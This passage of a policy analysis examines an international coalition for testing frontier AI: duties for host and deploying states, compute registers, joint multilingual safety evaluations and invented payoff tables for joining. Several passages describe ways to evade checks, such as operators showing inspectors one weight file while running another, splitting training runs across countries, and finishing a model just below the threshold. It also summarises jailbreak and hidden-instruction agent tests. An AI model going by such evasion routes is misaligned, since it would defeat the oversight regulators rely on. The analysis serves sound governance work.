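This is why hosting and deploying states may want guaranteed access in return for accepting a coalition's conditions. The guarantee could not cover a model that had failed its tests, and it would have to let a government act quickly if it discovered a serious danger. But a developer home state could promise to treat users in other member states like its own, to explain any restriction to their governments in confidence, and to keep access open for their testing institutes. The first promise would have ruled out the American-only release of June 26. The US government is unlikely to give up its power over exports altogether, so the promise about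 testing institutes may be the easiest to obtain.

Some states have already made such bargains on their own. According to another Chatham House analysis, the United Arab Emirates gave up aiming for full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in data centres. The Emirates had money and energy to offer, but most deploying states have much less of both. The "trusted partners" scheme that governments discussed around the G7 summit in June could also leave these states out. A coalition could instead offer access on equal terms to any state that met its testing condition.

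### What hosting states can check

A state does not automatically know what happens in the data centres it hosts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that American AI infrastructure abroad would give Washington a better view of AI development and a way to deny access to adversaries. The host may see only a building that uses a lot of electricity. It has the most bargaining power before construction, when the company still needs land, a grid connection and permits. Norway helped launch the September call for mandatory testing, and the United States is backing data-centre investment there. Norway could, for instance, make reporting and inspection conditions of the permit.

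The basic duty would be to keep a register of advanced chips and of the customers who rent enough of them to train a frontier model. Data-centre operators would have to report quickly. At the realistic speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk in less than two weeks:

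*time to reach 10^25 FLOP = 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days*

Annual or even quarterly reports could arrive after the developer had finished training and released the model, so operators should notify the government before a large training run begins. A developer could also train a model in stages in different countries, so that no host saw enough computing to cause concern. To detect this, hosting states would need to send their reports to a shared register that totaled the computing used across all stages.

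Inspectors could then check that a data centre was running the model that had passed the tests. One way is to use a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the file of weights. Changing the file changes the fingerprint. The institute that tested the model would record its fingerprint, and an inspector in the hosting state would compare it with that of the copy in use. However, an operator could show the inspector one file and run another. The fingerprint also does not cover the filters and monitoring around the model, which may be what made it safe enough to release. Because developers update their models often, the coalition would have to decide which updates required a new test.

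The June order raises a further difficulty, because the United States regards a hosting state's inspectors as foreign nationals. While the order was in force, Norwegian officials could not have examined Mythos even in a data centre in Norway. They might still have been able to count chips, read customer records or compare fingerprints, since none of these requires using the model. A coalition should base the hosting state's duties on such checks and leave tests of the model's abilities to institutes that have an agreement with the developer.

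### Developers that move to avoid tests

If one member enforces strict tests and another does not, a developer has a reason to move its training to the second. It could rent chips in an existing data centre there and start training within days. Each hosting state would also be tempted to accept the business for the jobs and tax revenue.

A government can rarely prove why a company moved, so a promise by members to turn away developers who relocate to avoid tests would be hard to enforce. Mistral's planned site in Sweden, for example, may have nothing to do with French rules. Developers choose locations for cheap electricity, cool weather, available chips or subsidies, and a developer that wanted to avoid tests would cite the same reasons.

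A better rule would apply regardless of why a developer moved. The hosting state would let a frontier training run begin only if the developer had a testing agreement with an institute that the coalition accepted. A company that moved for cheap power would keep its existing agreement. Moving to another member state to avoid testing would not work, because every member state would have the same requirement. If a test had already begun, the institute that started it would finish it, and the new host would enforce any resulting limits. Otherwise, a developer that expected to fail could leave halfway through and start again elsewhere.

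This removes the advantage of moving between members but not of moving outside the coalition. Members could respond by refusing to buy the resulting model, but this works only if together they are a large market. They could also refuse to rent the company computing power to run the model. Many developers would find that computing power harder to replace than a training site, because users get faster responses from nearby data centres. Hosting states would lose some business by applying the rule, so they have a good claim to the access guarantees the coalition offers.

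### What deploying states can do

Deploying states often see harm first, but the victim of an AI-assisted fraud or cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used. A useful reporting duty would therefore require a government to record what happened, which systems were affected and why it suspected AI. Developers, which keep records of how people use their models, could then help trace the source. Under the US government's AI plan, banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks to a national centre so that others could fix the same weakness, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A coalition could link national centres of this kind.

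Deploying states can also test models in languages that developers neglect. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment that gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, 75 harmful requests in English and the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 to the 375 requests in the other languages (9.3%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the English rate were also 9.3%, 75 requests would produce no unsafe answers less than once in a thousand tries. However, the experiment used machine translation and had another model judge the answers, and Llama-3.1-8B is far smaller than a frontier model.

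Local testing should cover products as well as models. A ministry may connect a model to its benefits records, add instructions in the national language and let it send letters to claimants. The model's developer will not have tested that combination. Singapore's institute has published advice on how to test such complete systems. The ministry is well placed to do this testing because it has the records, the staff and examples of typical requests.

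A third duty concerns people who modify open-weight models. The EU's compute-based rule can miss them, including those who cheaply remove a model's safeguards. If a company in Nairobi sells a modified model, Kenya may be the only state with authority over that company. Kenya would have to require testing before the model is sold, with another member's institute running the tests if necessary. Nobody could reliably stop individuals from modifying models at home, so the duty should apply only to those who offer modified models to others.

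Finally, governments can refuse to buy untested models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that US federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation and, in sensitive settings, stop buying products that rely on such systems. A deploying state could easily copy this rule, though its suppliers would have to disclose which models their products contain.

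However, "tested" would need a careful definition. Under OpenAI's plan, the US testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. A model could therefore be on sale in the United States after a worrying result or no official result. A ministry in another country should ask for the findings and how the developer responded to them, both of which OpenAI wants developers to publish.

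### The network of institutes and its joint tests

A network of national testing institutes that began in 2024 already does some of this work. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only member from Africa. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

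The members have published three joint tests. The first, a pilot in November 2024, ran a model on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to compare methods.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, from early 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards ("jailbreaks"). Singapore ran all the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An automated judge marked the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the marks.

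On average, human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, often because a model gave a warning followed by harmful information and the judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

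The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the second, on cyberattacks. For the first part, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

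One model passed 46% of these tasks on average and the other passed 23%. These rates are low partly because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. One of the models passed most often in English, but the other did not. Automated judges again did worse than human reviewers, and the two disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. It also translated and reviewed the Kiswahili material. The others probably could not have made this contribution. But one test in a language does not settle whether a model is safe in that language. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) point out in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* that this work covers fraud and leaks by agents, but not how well models refuse ordinary harmful requests in Kiswahili.

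Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the three. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth alone cannot explain the difference. Adan and colleagues also caution that the reports may leave things out, and that either country may have chosen its role.

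An institute that only translates prompts and marks answers cannot repeat a test when the developer updates its model, or investigate a danger that the lead institute considers unimportant. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish separately. They also recommend access terms that last several years. A coalition that required deploying states to test in local languages should ensure that they get direct access to the models in return.

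The joint tests are weaker evidence about whether such institutes could check a frontier model before release. They were meant to improve testing methods, and the network warned against reading the second as a judgement on whether any model was safe to release. The second test also used only open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. Such models are a good starting point for a new institute, because no foreign government can withdraw a copy the institute already has.

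### What a testing institute costs

The available budgets differ so much that they belong to quite different kinds of institution. The British figures come from the country's AI Security Institute, and the American ones from the Institute for Progress. The Australian figures come from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of released government papers. The Canadian figure comes from Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*.

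| Institute | Funding | Staff and role |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff, with priority access to public supercomputers |
| United States | About $15 million in 2026 | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Part of a government department |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Four teams, one of which tests models; no legal powers over companies |

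The Institute for Progress estimates that the American centre would need $26 million a year for a basic service and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. It then adds 10% for further overheads, and 18% of the new total for outside contracts and computing. On those assumptions, a small institute with ten testers would cost:

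*10 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $4.5 million a year*

Managers and support staff would add to this cost, while salaries would be lower in many countries. The sum is small for Australia but large for a poor state with few AI specialists, and those specialists could earn far more at a developer. Recruiting testers may be harder than funding them. If 50 deploying states each hired ten testers, they would need 500, several times the technical staff of the British institute.

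A state can do some useful work with far fewer resources. Adan and colleagues describe a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that needed only about 20 hours of computing on an advanced chip. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then begin with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. A health ministry choosing between two chatbots might need a few hundred questions in local languages and some nurses to mark the answers.

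Australia's timetable suggests how long a richer state needs. The government announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to have its own frontier testing running five months later, by the end of April 2026. Australia had already taken part in the network's tests. A coalition could reasonably give a state with no experience several years, but giving Australia that long would be hard to justify.

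### A shared institute or another state's results

States that cannot afford their own institute could share one. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose regional centres with shared computing, multilingual datasets and a voluntary fund. They cite an estimate that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. On the cost assumptions above, a regional institute with 30 testers would cost about $13.6 million a year. Ten states sharing it would each pay about $1.4 million, while a state building its own team a third of the size would pay $4.5 million.

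Sharing an institute makes particular sense where countries have a common language, as Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda do with Kiswahili. A developer would also find it easier to deal with one institute than with ten. But the members would have to agree on where to put the institute, whom to hire and which model to test first. Each government would still need a few people of its own to interpret the results and collect incident reports. Like a national institute, a shared one would depend on developers and their home states for access to closed models.

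The easiest choice is to recognise tests by the developer's home state. In its June 2026 blueprint, published ten days before the access order, OpenAI calls on democracies to develop compatible safety frameworks and asks for common standards so that an audit in one country is usable in others. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, also by OpenAI, adds that a network of national institutes could agree on methods and "recognize trusted evidence". OpenAI would benefit because it would face fewer repeated tests. Small states would get results that they could never have produced themselves, and scarce testers could spend their time on new models instead of repeating one another's work.

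The main objection is that users would depend on a tester with an interest in the product. The US government collects taxes from its AI companies, relies on their models for security work, and wants them to stay ahead of China's. According to the Institute for Progress, CAISI's tasks include helping American companies succeed and making American standards the global default. These interests don't mean that CAISI's tests are dishonest, but a government in Nairobi would have reason to wonder how much the commercial stakes had influenced a borderline result. The same would be true of Chinese tests of Alibaba's models.

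The June order shows that a home state's interests do not always make it lenient, since the US government stopped two models that its own officials had helped test. But foreign users could not see the evidence, and they would have been just as badly placed if the US government had kept quiet about a flaw that its agencies found useful.

Some results would help attackers, so the home state should not disclose everything. Canada's institute advises evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyberattacks. A coalition could require the home state to disclose at least what OpenAI says a good evaluation should report: which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. Another member's institute could see the rest in confidence.

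That institute could also repeat part of the test. In the network's second exercise, Australia reran the Mandarin prompts and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing set-up changed Singapore's results. A coalition could have an institute from a country without a competing developer rerun a sample of each home state's tests in the same way. Deploying states would then accept the result for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with biological weapons, and add their own tests for local languages and public services. If a home state refused to let anyone repeat the sample, the other members should be free to withhold recognition.

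## One coalition under four sets of entry terms

States will accept testing duties only if they gain more from membership than they give up. This section compares four sets of entry terms for an invented coalition of five states, and examines what happens to each set when a developer grows or moves.

- A is rich and has two frontier developers.
- B is a middle-income state with one developer, which publishes its models' weights. Its largest training run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the coalition's threshold of 10^26.
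- C is rich and hosts large data centres for foreign companies, but has no developer.
- D is a middle-income state with a modest regulator. Its firms and ministries use AI widely.
- E is poor and uses AI through foreign cloud services.

### What each state would owe

A small core of duties makes sense for all five states. Each would report serious incidents, recognise accepted test results, and use its existing powers against a model that fails testing. The full set of duties adds an office that makes developers submit to tests, an institute that runs the tests, and checks on any large data centre.

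The delayed terms copy the Montreal Protocol. They give B, D and E a five-year delay because of their income, and D and E can also draw on a fund.

| State | Identical duties | Fixed list of developer states | Identical duties, with delay and funding | Activity-based rule with a core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full set now | Full set now | Full set now | Core, tests of its developers, data-centre checks |
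| B | Full set now | Core | Full set after five years | Core, and notice before any run above the threshold |
| C | Full set now | Core | Full set now | Core, data-centre checks |
| D | Full set now | Core | Full set after five years, with funding | Core |
| E | Full set now | Core | Full set after five years, with funding | Core |

### Who joins

A state joins if:

*access benefit + safety benefit > cost of compliance*

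Access means guaranteed use of other members' models and markets. Safety means the test findings and early warnings that only members receive. If A's developers have to pass tests, outsiders are safer too, so this benefit gives nobody a reason to join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined this problem with two models of agreements that no third party can enforce. The results of both suggested that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

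All the costs below are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

- The core costs each state 1.
- The office for supervising developers costs 2.
- The institute costs 5, which would pay for about ten testers.
- Data-centre checks cost A and C 3 each.
- The tests cost A another 30 through delayed releases and lost sales.
- A loses a further 20 if B's developer can compete without tests. A's government expects that developer to cross the threshold soon, so it counts this loss whenever the terms would leave B exempt.

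The table shows each state's benefits minus its costs, before any funding and assuming that the other four join.

| State | Benefits (access + safety) | Identical duties | Fixed list | Delay, years 1–5 | Delay, from year 6 | Activity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 + 25 = 55 | +14 | −6 | −6 | +14 | +14 |
| B | 8 + 4 = 12 | +4 | +11 | +12 | +4 | +11 |
| C | 10 + 4 = 14 | +3 | +13 | +3 | +3 | +10 |
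| D | 5 + 2 = 7 | −1 | +6 | +7 | −1 | +6 |
| E | 2 + 1 = 3 | −5 | +2 | +3 | −5 | +2 |

D and E stay out under identical duties because they would have to pay for an office and an institute despite having no developer to test. If 10 of A's 30 in access benefits comes from selling AI in D and E, their absence also cuts A's balance from +14 to +4. If B, which is worth another 12 to A, also stayed out, A's balance would fall to −8 and the coalition would collapse.

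Funding can prevent this. D needs a little more than 1 a year and E a little more than 5, so a fund of 7 would bring both in. Paying for the whole fund would be in A's own interest, because A's balance would be 14 − 7 = +7, compared with +4 without D and E.

The fixed list is the cheapest option for everyone except A. A stays out because B's developer would never have to take the tests, an objection similar to the US Senate's to Kyoto. Without A, whose companies supply most of the models, the other four would get almost nothing in return for their duties. If competition from B cost A less than 14 a year instead of 20, A and everyone else would join, but the coalition would still have no right to test B's next model.

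The delay gives D and E a reason to sign, but it does not change what compliance costs them afterwards. From year six, each would be better off leaving, or staying and neglecting its duties, unless the fund paid the difference. A's problem comes earlier, because B's developer could go untested for five years. A's balance over ten years would still be 5 × (−6) + 5 × 14 = +40, so a patient government might accept the delay, but one facing an election in year three might not. If the delay did not cover models above the compute threshold, A's balance would be +14 a year from the start.

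All five join under the activity-based rule, even without a fund. But E's margin is thin. If E had no office that could collect incident reports, the core might cost it 4 instead of 1, and it would need about 2 a year in support, still much less than the 7 needed under identical duties.

Under the activity-based rule, only A would have an institute, so the other members would depend on A's tests of its own companies. The balances do not account for this weakness. B, C and D could share a second institute for 5 a year, or about 1.7 each, and all three would still be better off as members.

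### Whether the leading state wants an agreement at all

If A's benefits were worth less than 41 a year, it would stay out under all four sets of terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on building treaty checks into AI chips, considers the choice to join or stay out for two rivals in a race to develop AI. It finds that the leader may refuse to join if it is likely to win, values winning highly and sees little risk of catastrophe. But joining can be in the leader's interest even with an 80% chance of winning.

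A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 to the leader, and that losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. The leader has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and the race carries a 10% risk of one. If winning is worth 1.3:

*value of racing = 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.3 ≈ 0.94*

This is less than 1, so the leader joins. If winning is worth 1.5, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader stays out. The other state could then offer concessions that make cooperation worth more than 1.08. In the five-state coalition, these concessions might include a larger say over testing methods.

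*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other incentives that researchers have proposed, including joint research laboratories and sharing AI technology with states that are behind. Sharing technology would help A more than a laboratory would, since A already has the researchers. It may also appeal to leading states that want more of the world market.

The other members can also threaten to withhold something. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that might decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to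 start.

Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a generous target for that period before agreeing to take part. In effect, the penalty depended on the country's willingness to accept it.

B, C, D and E should therefore be able to act without A's approval if A stopped testing its developers, for instance by refusing A's new models. Barrett warns that severe trade penalties are often not credible, and that states facing effective penalties may try to weaken the duties in advance. Both warnings apply because D's ministries rely on A's models.

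A threat of this kind is more credible when most of the market has joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how each new member of the Montreal Protocol shrank the refrigerant market left to outsiders, until they had little choice but to join. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the protocol's trade restrictions. The combined market of B, C and D matters to A's companies in a way that D's alone does not, which is another reason to keep the core easy enough for all of them to meet.

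### What research on other treaties found

The invented numbers are based on the assumption that burdensome duties discourage states from joining and that funding encourages them. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested similar ideas on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text had features such as specific targets, monitoring or financial help, then used a statistical model to relate these features to the number of countries that had ratified by 2006. The model controlled for how long each treaty had been open and what kind of problem it addressed.

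| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Help for any member | +79% | Yes |
| Help for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| A way to settle disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

The effects multiply. For a treaty with both specific targets and help for developing countries, the model predicts:

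*0.70 × 7.48 ≈ 5.2 times the ratifications of a treaty with neither*

A treaty that would otherwise attract 20 countries would attract 14 with targets alone and about 105 with both targets and help. This fits the five-state example, in which demanding duties keep D and E out unless they receive money. Help also had a stronger effect among the poorest countries.

The size of that effect is probably misleading. Bernauer and colleagues point out that negotiators are most likely to include help when a problem requires many rich and poor countries to take part. Some of those treaties might have attracted many members without it. The bias may be in the opposite direction for targets, because negotiators who expect resistance can weaken a treaty before anyone decides whether to ratify it. The study also covers only treaties that governments concluded, so if A had refused to negotiate, the failure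 would not appear in the data.

The finding on monitoring is encouraging for a coalition that wants to inspect data centres, but Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that most of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties was too weak to deter any state from joining. A safety test that can delay a product worth billions of dollars is a much stronger measure.

The study classifies Kyoto as a treaty with specific targets, although most of its members had none, so it cannot show whether more states join when duties are identical or when they differ. It also counts every ratification equally, so a testing coalition that included B, C, D and E but not A would score four out of five while missing both frontier developers.

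Barrett sets a stricter standard. He argues that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require a large change in behaviour, all at once, and that fixing one often makes another worse. When the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded more credit for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would ratify, which kept them in but reduced the treaty's effect. In the AI coalition, E could join easily if its only duty were to attend an annual meeting, but its membership would not help anyone find a dangerous model.

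Adding members can also weaken an agreement. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) estimated how much membership in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), increased trade between pairs of countries. Both had their largest effect when they had the fewest members, and as more states joined, the effect eventually became statistically insignificant.

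Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, leaving only one judge in December 2019. The trade figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Bearce and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that adding members need not weaken an agreement if members may set their policies at different levels. This argument supports lighter duties for D and E, as long as no one can block a test in A.

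### B's developer crosses the threshold

Suppose all five states have joined. Two years later, B's developer plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold. Training will take four months, and the developer intends to publish the weights a month after that. The coalition therefore has five months to make sure someone tests the model.

This is a likely change. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If B's developer keeps pace:

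*time to reach the threshold = 5.2 months × log₂(10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^25)) ≈ 1.7 months*

In practice, compute rises in jumps from one model to the next, so the developer's next model would probably cross the threshold. Even a developer at a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 17 months.

Under identical duties, B already has an office and an institute, so it can test the model before release. Under the activity-based rule, the duties take effect when the developer gives notice. B has no institute of its own in this case, but the one it shares with C and D could run the test.

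With a fixed list, B doesn't have to test anything until the members add it to the list, which probably requires B's consent. Saudi Arabia's move to heavier nuclear inspection took fifteen months from its announcement, even though the kingdom had agreed to it. At that speed, B would join the list ten months after the weights became public. The delayed terms would be slower still, leaving B three more years before it had to test anything, unless the delay excluded models above the threshold.

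B's own interests also change. If the tests cost its developer 6 a year, the full set of duties costs B 14, against benefits of 12. B would then have a reason to leave, under both identical duties and the activity-based rule. Sharing the institute makes the difference:

*B's balance = 12 − (1 + 2 + 6 + 1.7) = +1.3*

The shared institute would therefore do more than provide a check on A. It would also make it affordable for B to stay.

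### A developer in A moves its training to C

Suppose one of A's developers rents chips in C's data centres. If only the training moves, A still has authority over the developer. Under the activity-based rule, A makes the developer submit the model, and C checks the data centre and does not let the run start without a testing agreement. C already pays for those checks, so the move does not change C's balance.

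Identical duties also cover the model immediately, but A and C each have an institute and a claim to test it, so they would need to agree in advance that A leads. The delayed terms work the same way, since C is rich and has the full set of duties from the start. With a fixed list, A could still order a test, but C would not have to report the training run or admit an inspector.

The company might instead move its head office and staff to C as well. Under a fixed list, it would then escape testing, because A would have lost its authority and C would not be on the list. C would have little reason to agree to change the list. If testing this one developer cost 15 a year, C's costs with its own institute would rise to 26, against benefits of 14. C would need more than 12 a year in new taxes and jobs to cover the difference. A frontier developer could probably bring that much, but C could have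 the same taxes and jobs without the tests by staying off the list.

| Terms | B's developer crosses the threshold | A's developer trains in C | A's developer moves to C entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | Tests apply at once | At once, if A and C agree who leads | At once |
| Fixed list | About 15 months, if B consents | At once, but without checks in C | About 15 months, if C consents |
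| Delay and funding | After three more years | At once | At once |
| Activity-based rule | At once | At once | At once |

The activity-based rule covers all three changes as quickly as identical duties do, without requiring D and E to pay for an institute. But the duties never begin if the developer hides the training run and the hosting state does not check.

### What should trigger graduation

For a developer home state, the best trigger for heavier duties is a plan to train a model above the threshold. For a hosting state, it is approval of a data centre large enough to train such a model. Both triggers occur before the model exists. The revised Small Quantities Protocol for nuclear material has a similarly early trigger.

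A fixed compute threshold will catch more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, in line with trends from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast was 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI more recently projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both projections use a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

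Public records probably miss some of these models, so the coalition would need reports from developers and, as a check, from the data centres they use.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would give the institutes a steadier workload, but it could miss B entirely. For example, if A's largest run used 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of it would equal the coalition's current threshold. If A's and B's developers both increased their compute fivefold in a year, the moving threshold would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP and B's largest run would be 4 × 10^26. B would still be exempt, although its new model used four times the compute that required a test the year before.

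The coalition should therefore keep the fixed threshold and raise it only when tests show that models of that size no longer add much danger.

### Who decides, and how much notice a state gets

The United Nations has a graduation procedure for the least developed countries, poor states that receive trade benefits and other help. Bangladesh began the process in 2018 and was due to leave the group on November 24, 2026, but its government asked for more time. In June, Xinhua's *Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation* reported that the UN's expert committee had accepted the request even though it found Bangladesh well above all three thresholds, with a very low risk of falling back.

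The Economic and Social Council then referred Bangladesh's request to the General Assembly, as The Daily Star's *UN body refers Bangladesh's 3-year LDC extension request to General Assembly* reported in July. According to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026), at the end of October the Assembly approved November 24, 2029 as the new date for Bangladesh's graduation from least-developed-country status, and also gave Nepal three more years. Without the extensions, both countries would have lost duty-free access to European markets.

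The extension is easy to defend for trade, because Bangladesh's exporters face a real loss and the delay puts nobody in danger. But three years is a long time in AI. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, the compute used to train frontier models would grow 125-fold. B's developer could train and publish its model in just the five months between the committee's view and the Assembly's vote.

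A political body should therefore not decide whether B has graduated. The coalition's technical staff could apply the trigger to the developer's notice and the data-centre records. B could appeal, for instance if the staff had overestimated the compute, but the testing duty would apply in the meantime because an unnecessary test would do B far less harm than an untested release could do to everyone.

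The notice period should also differ by duty. A developer might have to notify its home state a month before a large run begins, to give the testers time to arrange staff and access. The duty to submit the model would apply from that notice. B could have two years to set up its own office, with the shared institute's staff filling in until then. If its developer closed or stopped training frontier models, the extra duties would end, but B would still have to deal with incidents involving models already released.

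### States that avoid crossing the line

Crossing the threshold costs B 8 a year even if B shares an institute. B's government might therefore encourage its developer to stay just below the threshold, or overlook a misleading report. Governments face a similar temptation with aid. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs that countries understate their national income, because those in poorer groups qualify for cheaper aid. For AI, the figures come from companies, which have a stronger interest in the result than the government does.

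A developer that really stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has given up some capability, which may be a reasonable outcome. A more serious problem is a developer that publishes a model just below the threshold for someone else to finish. If B's developer published its current model, a company in D could add 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training and bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26, although neither company would have crossed the threshold alone. The rule should therefore count all the compute behind a model, whoever supplied it, and require the company that completes the model to submit it for testing.

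The coalition can also make graduation less burdensome. The duties could rise in steps, as capital requirements for banks do, with lighter checks for models at, say, a third of the threshold. B's developer would then know the testers before its first full test. Crossing the threshold could also bring a reward, such as the right to sell a tested model in every member state without another test. If that right were worth more than 8 a year to B, its government would want the developer to cross.
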